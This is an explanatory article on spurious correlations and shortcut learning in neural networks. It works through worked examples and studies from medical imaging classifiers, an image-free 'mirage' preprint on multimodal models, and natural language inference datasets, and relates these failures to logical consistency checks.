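# Spurious correlations in neural networks and the logical inconsistencies they produce

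## What shortcuts and logical consistency are

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a probability. It has many adjustable numbers, called parameters. An optimisation procedure, rather than a person, sets them by fitting the network to examples, and the resulting decision rule can differ from the one its designers intended. The network may get right answers by relying on a cue that merely accompanies them, which researchers call a shortcut. It may also give contradictory answers to related questions, which is a failure of logical consistency. People often confuse these two faults, though either can occur without the other.

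### How training rewards a cue

A classifier assigns each input to one of several categories. To train one, engineers collect examples with the right label attached and compute a loss, a number that grows as the network's output departs from the label. An optimiser then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. The quantity that it lowers is an average over the n training examples:

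R(f) = (1/n) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its label and f the network. The formula has no term for why an answer is right. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that learns to sort birds from pictures and labels, without any description of what defines each kind of bird. The network can therefore lower R by using any property of the input that helps predict the label.

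How much weight such a property can attract is easiest to see in a small example from Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. The task is to predict y from two numbers, x₁ and x₂, of which x₁ is a cause of y and x₂ an effect:

y = x₁ + noise of variance σ²

x₂ = y + noise of variance 1

Changing x₂ by hand would leave y where it was. Yet the linear predictor with the smallest average squared error is

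ŷ = x₁/(σ² + 1) + σ²·x₂/(σ² + 1)

With σ² = 10, the predictor puts about 91% of the weight on x₂ because this reduces the average squared error from 10, with x₁ alone, to about 0.91. If somebody later fixes x₂ at one million regardless of y, the predictor that uses both numbers misses by roughly 900,000, while the one that uses only x₁ remains as accurate as before.

The link between x₂ and y is a spurious correlation, meaning a statistical link between a cue and the right answer that holds in the data at hand, but not because the cue determines the answer. Definitions of the term vary slightly. Statisticians generally use it to mean "not causal", but *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that a non-causal link can be perfectly dependable, as with the tide and the brightness of the night, which both follow the phase of the moon. Arjovsky and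 colleagues call a correlation spurious when they do not expect it to hold in future as it held in the past. Steinmann and colleagues define the term relative to the task, so the water behind a duck is spurious evidence for classifying the bird by its own characteristics but relevant evidence for classifying it by habitat.

It would be a mistake to think of the fit as having gone wrong. The training distribution is the process, with its particular frequencies, that produced the training examples, and on fresh data from that process a spurious cue can be a real help. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove a trade-off for one family of models which implies exactly this. (Why training prefers some cues to others is a further question.)

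### Clever Hans and the definition of a shortcut

Psychologists first met this problem in a German horse named Hans, who in the early 1900s appeared to read, count and add, tapping out his answers with a hoof. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes varying what the questioner knew. Hans answered correctly 98% of the time when the questioner could see the number on a placard, but only 8% of the time when nobody present could see it. On sums, the corresponding scores were 29 out of 31 and 3 out of 31. When Hans wore large blinders, he got 89% of answers right if he could see the questioner, but only 2 out of 35 if he could not. Questioners unknowingly jerked their heads up very slightly when the taps reached the right number, and Hans stopped tapping when he saw this.

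Machine learning researchers used the word "shortcut" before it was defined. *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction* (2015) uses it when discussing a network trained to predict the relative position of two patches of a photograph. The task was supposed to force the network to recognise objects, but for some images the network could instead locate the patches using chromatic aberration, a lens defect that varies across the picture.

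Five years later, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave a general definition in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder tests, such as use in the real world. In their account, only some possible rules fit the training examples, and only some of those also work on new examples from the same distribution. A rule that does both but fails on data from a different distribution is a shortcut. If it works on that data too, it uses the intended feature, which is the property the model was supposed to use, such as the signs of disease in an X-ray.

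Their demonstration used pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. A simple network scored well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance when position no longer matched shape. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, an essay by three of the same researchers, explains that shape and position both solved the training task, so there was no reason to expect the network to favour shape.

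A spurious correlation is a property of the data, while a shortcut is a decision rule that a model learns from that correlation. The shortcut works on data like the training data and fails when the correlation changes. Data can contain a spurious correlation that the model does not rely on.

### Cows and camels in numbers

Arjovsky and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert. For example, 1,000 pictures might include 475 of cows on grass, 475 of camels on sand, 25 of cows on sand and 25 of camels on grass. A rule that uses only the background, which labels grass "cow" and sand "camel", gets 950 of them right. A rule that uses the animal's shape would also get 950 right if it erred on one picture in twenty, whatever the background, because some pictures are blurred.

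| Pictures with the usual background | Background rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| 950 of 1,000 (as in training) | 95% right | 95% right |
| 500 of 1,000 (balanced) | 50% right | 95% right |
| 50 of 1,000 (pairing reversed) | 5% right | 95% right |

The move from the top row to either of the others is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. On the reversed set, a coin toss would be right ten times as often as the background rule. If the shape rule erred on 6% of the training pictures instead of 5%, the background rule would have the lower training error, so minimising training error would select the shortcut.

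*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows a similar problem with photographs of real cows. A commercial labelling service gave "cow" a confidence of 0.99 for a cow on an alpine pasture, but for two pictures of cows by the sea, its top five labels included "beach" and "water" and not "cow". Three photographs only illustrate the problem, but the paper also measures it using camera traps (fixed cameras triggered by passing animals) at twenty sites in the American Southwest. A classifier mislabelled 19% of animal pictures from sites in its training data and 41% from new sites, although the mix of species was similar. *WildIng* (2026) uses the same camera-trap pictures to test recognition across continents.

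The scenery probably contributes to that gap, but the gap alone doesn't show that the model used the background rule. Beery and colleagues also trained a classifier on pictures cropped to the animal, which removed most of the scenery, and its error still rose from 8% to 20%, a proportionally larger increase than with the full pictures. Cameras, lighting and viewing angle also differ from site to site. A drop in accuracy after a shift is therefore evidence that a model depended on something in the old conditions, but identifying what it depended on takes a further experiment that changes one cue and keeps the rest fixed.

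### Consistency constraints

A consistency constraint is a rule that links a model's answers to several related inputs. Unlike the tests described so far, it doesn't require knowing the right answers. In the general form given by *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023), if the inputs x₁, x₂, … satisfy a relation P, then the answers f(x₁), f(x₂), … must satisfy a relation Q. In the paper's example, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, however accurate the first forecast was.

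Four constraints recur throughout the literature:

- Invariance: f(x′) = f(x) whenever x′ differs from x only in something irrelevant to the answer. A cow on sand is the same animal as a cow on grass.
- Negation: p(A) + p(not A) = 1. A model that gives "it will rain tomorrow" 70% must give "it will not rain tomorrow" 30%.
- Symmetry: R(a, b) ↔ R(b, a), for a relation R that runs both ways. If one sentence contradicts another, the second contradicts the first.
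- Transitivity: R(a, b) and R(b, c) → R(a, c), for a relation that carries over. If a entails b, and b entails c, then a entails c.

Symmetry and transitivity hold only for some relations. In natural language inference, the task is to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Contradiction is symmetric but not transitive, while entailment is transitive but not symmetric. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019) wrote out such rules for this task in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*. They call a prediction incorrect if it disagrees with what is known to be true, and they call predictions inconsistent if together they break a known rule.

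The violation rate is the share of tested cases in which a model's answers break a given constraint. It can be misleadingly low for "if … then" rules, which are easy to satisfy by accident. If a model answers the three yes-or-no questions in the transitivity rule at random, only one of the eight possible outcomes (yes, yes, no) breaks the rule, so its violation rate is 12.5%. Among the cases in which the "if" part holds, the rate is 50%. Li and colleagues report both kinds of rate for this reason. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, instead rescale the share of cases that satisfy the constraint, so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means the constraint always holds. On that scale, a model that satisfies the transitivity rule 90% of the time scores (0.90 − 0.875)/(1 − 0.875) = 0.2.

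A model is logically consistent if its answers satisfy the consistency constraints that apply. Consistent answers can still be false. Checking consistency requires only inputs and answers, so the same method works for image classifiers, language models and reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

### Why the two faults come apart

Pasting each of the 1,000 animals onto the other background changes the label the background rule gives to every animal, so the rule breaks invariance in 100% of cases.

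The model satisfies the other three constraints. It gives "cow" a probability of 1 on grass and "not a cow" a probability of 0, which sum to 1. If it is extended to pairs of pictures and answers "same species" whenever the backgrounds match, its answers are also symmetric and transitive. It still satisfies these constraints on the reversed set, where it names only 5% of the animals correctly. A tester who had not thought of swapping backgrounds would therefore find no contradictions, even though the model is nearly always wrong on that set. A shortcut can thus satisfy every constraint that someone has thought to check, and the one constraint that would expose it is hard to write down without already suspecting the cue. Passing an invariance check does not show much by itself either, because a predictor that ignores its input passes every such check. Arjovsky and colleagues mention this case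 as an invariance of no interest.

A model can also contradict itself without using a shortcut. The shape rule uses the intended feature but errs on 5% of pictures because of blur. If its errors on two photographs of the same cow are independent, its two answers differ in 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of such pairs. Randomness inside a model can also cause contradictions. Fluri and colleagues note that a randomised model may give conflicting answers to the same input. They also tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far above human level, and found rare positions where rotating or mirroring the board, which cannot matter to the outcome, moved its estimate of the winning chances by up to 69%. The check shows that at least one of the two estimates is badly wrong, but not which one or why, so a hidden cue may or may not be responsible.

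An ordinary test set doesn't reveal either fault. Researchers usually shuffle all the examples and set some aside for testing, so the test pictures come from the training distribution. About 95% of them will then have the usual background, and the background rule and the shape rule will score similarly. Geirhos and colleagues say it is impossible to tell the rules apart on such data. A larger test set from the same source only gives a more precise estimate of the 95% figure.

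Contradictions go undetected for a different reason, because accuracy is measured by scoring each answer separately, without comparing answers. High accuracy does give some protection, since two right answers cannot contradict each other. If both members of a pair were typical draws from the training distribution, a model with 5% error could break a constraint on at most 10% of pairs. But the inputs that reveal a contradiction are seldom typical. Swapping the background turns a common picture into a rare one, and the background rule fails on the rare ones, so a rule can be 95% accurate and still have a violation rate of 100%. Li and colleagues found a similar gap in a real model, which scored about 90% on its test set but broke a rule of inference in about 46% of the sentence triples to which the rule applied.

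## Medical image classifiers that read the hospital instead of the disease

An X-ray shows traces of both the patient's disease and the hospital that took the image. Hospitals use different scanners, place different markers beside the patient and compress their files differently, and some have far more sick patients than others. A network trained on images from several hospitals can therefore lower its loss by recognising the hospital, much as the background rule used grass and sand. Three studies from 2018 to 2021 found this, or something close to it, in networks that are now dated. Research up to 2026 has found subtler cues, including one that is part of the tumour's biology.

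### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Some of this difference was real, because most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which technicians bring to inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, whereas every Indiana image showed an outpatient. The labelling also contributed, because the program that read Mount Sinai's radiology reports counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist mentioned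 it only as a possibility.

The researchers trained a convolutional neural network, then the standard type for images, on pooled images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. They then tested it on new patients and measured its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is the chance that the network scores a randomly chosen image with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

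| Test images | AUC of the network trained on both hospitals |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai, pooled | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The pooled score is higher than the score at either hospital alone because AUC compares pairs of images, one with pneumonia and one without. Within one hospital, the network has to tell the sick patient from the healthier one by something that varies between patients. In the pooled set, about three in four pairs consist of a pneumonia image from Mount Sinai and a pneumonia-free image from the NIH, so the network can rank them correctly just by recognising the hospital.

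Zech and colleagues checked how far this alone would go, using a ranking that ignored the pictures and put every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. Its AUC was 0.861. The figure is easy to reproduce. Let a be the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai, and b the share of the other images that come from the NIH. The ranking gets a·b of the pairs right, and pairs from the same hospital are ties, which count as half:

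AUC = ab + ½[a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b] = (a + b)/2

With a ≈ 0.92 and b ≈ 0.80, this gives 0.86.

The paper mainly compares the network's score of 0.931 inside the training hospitals with its 0.815 outside them. The scores for the separate hospitals suggest that 0.931 overstated how well the network read lungs even inside the training hospitals. It ranked Indiana's patients about as well as Mount Sinai's and better than the NIH's, so it did not obviously get worse at reading lungs at Indiana. The Indiana score is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.745 to 0.885, because only 39 images there had pneumonia. Pooling the data also brought no clear benefit within either training hospital. Networks trained on one hospital alone scored 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at the NIH.

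Patients and labelling methods also differed between the sites, so the researchers ran an experiment that varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two training hospitals. They drew five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and held the overall pneumonia rate at 5%.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, pooled test set | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
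| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital did not predict the disease, the network did equally well on the pooled test set and in Indiana. As the hospital became more predictive, the pooled score rose and the Indiana score fell, though the fall is less certain because the Indiana intervals are wide and overlap. This is still the study's best evidence that the network used the hospital as a shortcut, since the cohorts differed only in how well the hospital predicted the disease.

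That the network could tell the hospitals apart is beyond doubt. Zech and colleagues trained another network to name the hospital, and it got 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images right, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the tokens would not have solved the problem, though. The researchers divided 100 NIH images into a grid of 49 squares, and on average about 36 squares were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. (Each square in such a network also draws on the pixels around it, so this somewhat exaggerates how much a single patch reveals.)

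Restricting the data to one hospital does not remove the problem. A network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1% compared with 32.8% in the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency department's images with black and white inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

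Zech and colleagues also describe a cue that would predict the label at almost any hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so many NIH images labelled as showing a collapsed lung also show the tube. A network that relied on tubes might score well at every hospital that treats the condition. But it would miss patients arriving in an emergency department who don't have a tube yet, and they are the ones who need the diagnosis.

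### COVID-19 X-rays from separate archives

COVID-19 created a more extreme version of the problem, because at first there were few images of it. Many research groups took their positive X-rays from one source and their negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, describe this as near worst-case confounding, since any systematic difference between the two sources then predicts the diagnosis perfectly. (Nature Machine Intelligence published the study in 2021.)

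They reproduced the usual method to test it. Their first dataset took its positives from a public collection of 408 X-rays, gathered from journal figures and websites, and its negatives from the NIH archive that Zech and colleagues had used. The second came entirely from the Valencia region of Spain, with positives from a collection of 1,596 images and negatives from one of 96,270. Networks trained on the first dataset did well on new images from it but lost half of their predictive performance on the second. Networks trained on the Valencia data, which the researchers had expected to be cleaner, also did well on new images from Valencia and poorly on the first dataset.

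A gap like this has other possible causes, and DeGrave and colleagues tested several. Simpler networks had the same gap, so excess complexity did not explain it. "Positive" may also have meant different things in the two datasets, because X-rays in journals probably show clearer signs of disease than those of everyone with a positive laboratory test. The researchers therefore relabelled the Valencia images, counting as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team audited hundreds of models and that architecture made little difference.

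Editing the images gave more direct evidence. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers that label the patient's left or right side between a positive and a negative X-ray. This divided the network's estimated odds of COVID-19 by about 280 for the positive image (a fall of 5.63 in log-odds) and multiplied them by about a million for the negative one (a rise of 13.85). Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. The researchers also moved the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in the positive archive, and this multiplied the odds by about 700. Neither edit changes the lungs, so the network broke the invariance constraint.

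The classifiers depended on the markers, but they may also have used signs of disease in the lungs. The researchers trained generative networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positives and vice versa. The generative networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed side markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The classifiers usually assigned the altered images to the new class. Both real and irrelevant signs therefore seem to have been available to the classifiers.

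DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of COVID-19. Half of that performance disappeared at new hospitals, and they argue that part of the rest was also spurious, because some cues carry over. In images from new hospitals, the networks could still recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back. If more men than women have the disease at both the old and new hospitals, a network that detects sex will do better than chance at both. The argument is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the remaining half such cues explain. Still, it shows that a good score at another hospital does not prove that a network uses the intended feature.

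### Surgical ink and an approved product

In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) found a shortcut in a melanoma classifier that was already on the market and approved as a medical device in Europe. Clinicians often mark suspicious moles with gentian violet, a purple dye, so ink and melanoma can easily be correlated in a collection of clinical photographs.

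The test used three sets of images of 130 lesions, 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas. Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019) reported that ink raised the melanoma scores and significantly reduced specificity, the share of harmless moles that the network correctly calls harmless. Winkler and colleagues then made heat maps, which show how strongly each part of an image affects the output, and these linked the extra false positives to the blue markings. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, which seems to describe the same experiment, reports 40% more false positives.

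Ink does not turn a mole into a melanoma, so this is another violation of invariance. It occurred even though the classifier had regulatory approval. The study included only 23 melanomas, so its estimate of false alarms is more reliable than its estimate of missed cancers.

### A shortcut made of real biology

In March 2026, a group led by Fayyaz Minhas at the University of Warwick published a study in Nature Biomedical Engineering of cues that, unlike side markers and ink, cannot be cropped out of an image. The networks in the study use microscope images of stained tumour tissue to predict biomarkers, such as whether a particular gene has a mutation, which otherwise require a separate molecular test. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* reports that the group analysed more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal,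 lung and endometrial cancers, and The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions* (2026) gives the exact number of patients as 8,221.

The main example in the Warwick announcement is BRAF, a gene whose mutations matter in cancer. Tumours with a BRAF mutation often also have microsatellite instability (MSI), a condition in which short repeated stretches of DNA change length because the cell fails to repair copying errors. A network trained to predict BRAF mutations can learn to recognise MSI instead and still usually predict the mutation correctly.

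A made-up example shows why an overall score hides this and a test within one subgroup reveals it. In a set of 1,000 tumours, 200 have MSI. Half of those have a BRAF mutation, compared with only 40 of the other 800. A rule detects MSI perfectly, uses no other information about the tumour, and predicts a BRAF mutation whenever it finds MSI.

| Tumours tested | BRAF mutations | Predictions right | AUC |
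|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 140 | 86% | 0.80 |
| 200 with MSI | 100 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 800 without MSI | 40 | 95% | 0.50 |

The rule looks useful across all the tumours. Among those with MSI, it gives every tumour the same answer, so it does no better than a coin toss at separating the mutated ones from the rest. Because MSI is constant within this subgroup, any ability that a network still has there must come from some other feature, which might be the effect of the BRAF mutation on the tissue. Among tumours without MSI, the rule is right 95% of the time but misses all 40 mutations, so accuracy can be a misleading score. Scoring the pneumonia network at Mount Sinai alone or at the NIH alone likewise holds the hospital constant.

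The Warwick group found that accuracy fell substantially when they tested real networks within subgroups, such as high-grade breast cancers only or MSI-positive tumours only. According to The Pathologist, accuracy fell similarly for networks that predict MSI itself in colorectal cancer when the researchers grouped cases by other molecular features linked to MSI. Accuracy did not fall to chance, so the networks may use both the shortcut and something more specific.

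Unlike a scanner mark, the link between MSI and BRAF mutation is biologically real. It comes from how these tumours develop, so it should also appear at other hospitals, and a network that relies on it could pass an external test that would have exposed the pneumonia network. It is still a spurious correlation in the sense used here, because MSI does not determine whether BRAF is mutated. The shortcut fails for patients who have MSI without a BRAF mutation, or the mutation without MSI.

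If the aim is to guess BRAF status correctly as often as possible in a population where BRAF mutations and MSI usually occur together, it is reasonable for a predictor to use MSI as evidence. Even the best possible predictor may then score lower within a subgroup than overall, so a fall in score does not by itself show that the network was trained badly. Relying on MSI is much harder to justify when the prediction is supposed to replace a molecular test. A doctor choosing a treatment for a patient with MSI already knows that tumours with MSI often have the mutation, and needs to know whether this one does. The Pathologist describes the study's "ideal" model as one that predicts a biomarker only from that biomarker's own effects on the tissue, which is a sensible standard for a replacement test, though stricter than a triage tool would need.

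The Warwick group also compared the networks with predictions based only on tumour grade, which pathologists already assign according to how abnormal the cells look. For certain prediction tasks, grade alone gave an accuracy score of around 75%, while the networks reached just over 80%. If guessing would score 50% on this measure, grade alone provides about five-sixths of the networks' improvement over guessing. This doesn't prove that the networks rely on grade, since two methods can reach similar scores in different ways. But it does mean that most of the improvement requires no signal specific to the biomarker, and a buyer who compared the networks only with guessing would badly overestimate what they add to grade.

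Microscope slides also contain cues from the laboratory that produced them. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of the field, lists staining methods, scanner optics, image compression and tissue thickness among the differences between centres, and calls generalisability the central barrier. Pathology networks may therefore need external tests to detect reliance on laboratory cues, as well as subgroup tests to detect reliance on misleading cues in the tumour itself.

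### Answers without an image

In March 2026, Mohammad Asadi, a data scientist at Stanford University, and his co-authors posted a preprint reporting that AI models that can answer questions about images often answered even when given no image. According to Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate*, the researchers gave 12 models prompts such as a request to identify the tissue in a microscope slide, sometimes with the slide attached and sometimes without it. Responses occasionally noted that the image was missing, but most described a slide that did not exist and gave an answer based on that description.

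The researchers call these descriptions mirages. They found mirages in all 12 models and across 20 subject areas, including satellite pictures and birds, and the effect was especially strong in medicine. When the prompt concerned a brain scan, chest X-ray, electrocardiogram or pathology slide, the invented findings tended towards conditions that need immediate follow-up. The preprint had not been peer reviewed when Live Science reported on it.

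For benchmarks, the more important result is that models also scored well on standard tests of image understanding without the images. Suppose, to use invented figures again, that a model gets 70% of a multiple-choice medical test right with the images and 60% without them, when guessing would give 25%. Only the last ten points are evidence that it uses the images. The other 35 points above guessing come from the wording of the questions, the answer options, general medical knowledge or material in its training data. Live Science notes that models often train on the same data that test writers use as a reference. The no-image score is therefore a baseline, like tumour grade in the Warwick study, and a benchmark's headline figure means little unless that baseline is reported too.

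If a model scores high without images, the test cannot distinguish models that use images from models that ignore them. The model may still use an image when it has one. An invariance check would not settle the matter either, since a model that ignores the X-ray would pass it. This requires the opposite test, which changes the image in a way that should change the answer. Asadi warns that, in practical use, a model may return fluent reports on a few corrupt or missing files in a large batch without any sign that something went wrong.

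### Ranking risky attributes before training

Most of these problems were discovered after a network had been trained. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration have developed a tool that examines the dataset before training, called G-AUDIT (Generalized Attribute Utility and Detectability-Induced Bias Testing). For each recorded attribute of the data, such as the year of collection or the patient's sex, it measures utility, which is how much the attribute reveals about the label, and detectability, which is how well the attribute can be recovered from the image or text.

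An attribute is a danger only if it both predicts the label and can be detected in the image. A network cannot use an attribute that leaves no trace in the image, and training does not reward it for using one that is unrelated to the label. The hospital in the pneumonia study would have ranked near the top on both counts, since it predicted pneumonia with an AUC of 0.861 by itself and a network could recognise it in more than 99.9% of the images from the two training hospitals.

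The Jerusalem Post reports two trials. In a set of images, the attributes with the highest risk were image height, image width and the year of collection. Image height plausibly matters because it can indicate which camera was used. In a set of health records used to study stigmatising language by physicians, clinical specialty ranked highest, above the patient's sex or race for several tasks. The article also describes a dataset from a cancer clinic and a general dermatology clinic. The clinics used different imaging systems, and many of the cancer clinic's pictures included rulers. A network could learn to associate rulers and camera quality with cancer, and would then be of little use to someone with a smartphone.

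*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tests COVID-19 X-ray datasets for shortcuts by building detector networks for particular properties, such as sharpness and contrast, and checking whether these detectors can separate positive from negative images. An AUC far from 0.5 means that a network could learn the property as a shortcut. The researchers found both shortcuts in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of those three came from BIMCV, the project that also supplied the positive images in DeGrave and colleagues' Valencia data, which did mislead networks. Either DeGrave and colleagues introduced a shortcut when they paired those images with negatives from another archive, or the shortcut was something other than sharpness and contrast.

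The main weakness of auditing data is that an audit can only rank attributes that someone has recorded or thought to look for. The inverted images at Mount Sinai went unnoticed until people looked through them. A high rank also shows only that a shortcut is available, so researchers still have to test whether a trained network uses it. An audit that included MSI would presumably flag it as a risk for predicting BRAF, but that correlation exists in the tumours themselves, so cleaning up the files would not remove it.

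### From lower scores to harm in clinics

It is fairly easy to show that a classifier scores lower at another hospital, but the drop alone does little to identify the cause. Scores can also drop within one institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024), a COVID-19 classifier reached an AUC of 0.76 on X-rays from one institution but only 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, for which collection continued almost a year longer. Patients, treatment and the virus could all have changed in that time. In pathology, the review of colorectal cancer studies notes that laboratories establish MSI by different methods, so a network's predictions may not match a new set of labels because those methods give different results.

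Performance does not always drop on external data. *Deep learning for tubes and lines detection in critical illness* tested a network that checks the position of breathing tubes, feeding tubes and catheters on X-rays. The network had an AUC of 0.967 on external data, compared with 0.972 to 0.973 in the original work. Shortcuts may help less with this task because tubes are distinct and clearly visible on X-rays, but the AUC alone cannot confirm that.

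Controlled tests, such as the marker swap, can identify the cue a network uses, but not how often that cue would change a diagnosis in ordinary use. The swap changed the output of DeGrave and colleagues' network by a factor of a million, but it would never occur in a hospital that puts the same style of marker on every X-ray. There, the network might instead score every patient too high, or every patient too low.

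None of the studies described here followed patients whose doctors relied on a network's output. Zech and colleagues simulated a screening programme on stored images, and the Warwick group worked from patient samples. The studies therefore could not have documented an injury or wrong treatment caused by a shortcut, and the fact that they report none is not evidence that the networks are safe.

The COVID-19 networks may have had little clinical use to study. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's school of computer science, that it was safe to assume such use was "rare or nonexistent", because doctors usually relied on laboratory tests and hospitals are wary of liability. At least one of the networks, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest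 Radiographs* cites a systematic review, carried out a year into the pandemic, that found a lack of clinically viable imaging models, and names shortcut learning as one major reason. The best-documented consequence in this case is that a large amount of research produced few usable tools.

The melanoma classifier is more worrying because it was approved and doctors could buy it. Winkler and colleagues measured how ink changed its classifications of photographs, but not how many harmless moles surgeons removed as a result. That would require checking the records of the clinics that used it.

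## Sentence-inference models that judge by shared words

In medical images, the misleading cues came from scanners, side markers and the way hospitals sort their patients. In natural language inference, many of them come from the habits of the people who wrote the sentences. A model for this task reads a first sentence, the premise, and a second, the hypothesis, and labels the pair "entailment", "contradiction" or, if the hypothesis could be either true or false, "neutral". One premise in SNLI (Stanford Natural Language Inference), a widely used dataset, is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." Its three hypotheses amount to the following:

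| Label | Hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Entailment | At least three people are on the dock. |
| Neutral | To support her family, the woman is selling sticks. |
| Contradiction | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. |

### Cues in the second sentence

The creators of SNLI showed paid online workers the captions of photographs and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. This produced about 550,000 pairs. A later dataset, MultiNLI, extended the method to fiction, letters, telephone calls and other kinds of text. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that the workers had relied on a few shortcuts, all visible in the table above. To write a contradiction, they often added a negation. To write an entailment, they made the premise vaguer, so that a woman and two men became "at least three people". For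 a neutral sentence, they added a purpose that the caption did not mention. The instructions may have encouraged this. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, they gave the sample entailment "There are animals outdoors." In the finished dataset, "outdoors" and "animal" are among the five words most strongly linked to entailment.

Because of these habits, a model can often guess the label without reading the premise. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the words and word pairs of the hypothesis, and it got 67% of SNLI and about 54% of MultiNLI right. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network on hypotheses alone for ten datasets. It did better than always choosing the most common label on six of them,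 including SNLI, where it scored 69%, but not on the other four. The weakness therefore depends on the dataset. Poliak and colleagues also point out that some of this success could reflect knowledge of the world, since a hypothesis such as "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes" is true whatever the premise.

Newer networks still use these cues. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (December 2025) trained ELECTRA-Small, a compact language network, on SNLI. It scored 89.4% with both sentences and 61.6% with the hypothesis alone, when guessing would give 33.3%. The phrase "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in the training hypotheses, always with the label "contradiction".

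The network could thus have made half of its improvement over guessing without the premise. A network that reads both sentences may reach the same answers properly, so Román Jaimes goes a little too far in concluding that any score between 33.3% and 61.6% probably rests on spurious correlations. Finding out requires data in which the cue does not predict the label.

Gururangan and colleagues tested three networks separately on the pairs that their premise-blind classifier had got wrong and on those it had got right. On SNLI, the networks scored 69% to 73% on the first group and 92% to 93% on the second. The gap suggests that they relied on cues in the hypothesis, although the pairs in the first group may also be harder for other reasons, such as wrong labels. The scores also show that the networks used the premise, since the premise-blind classifier got every pair in the first group wrong.

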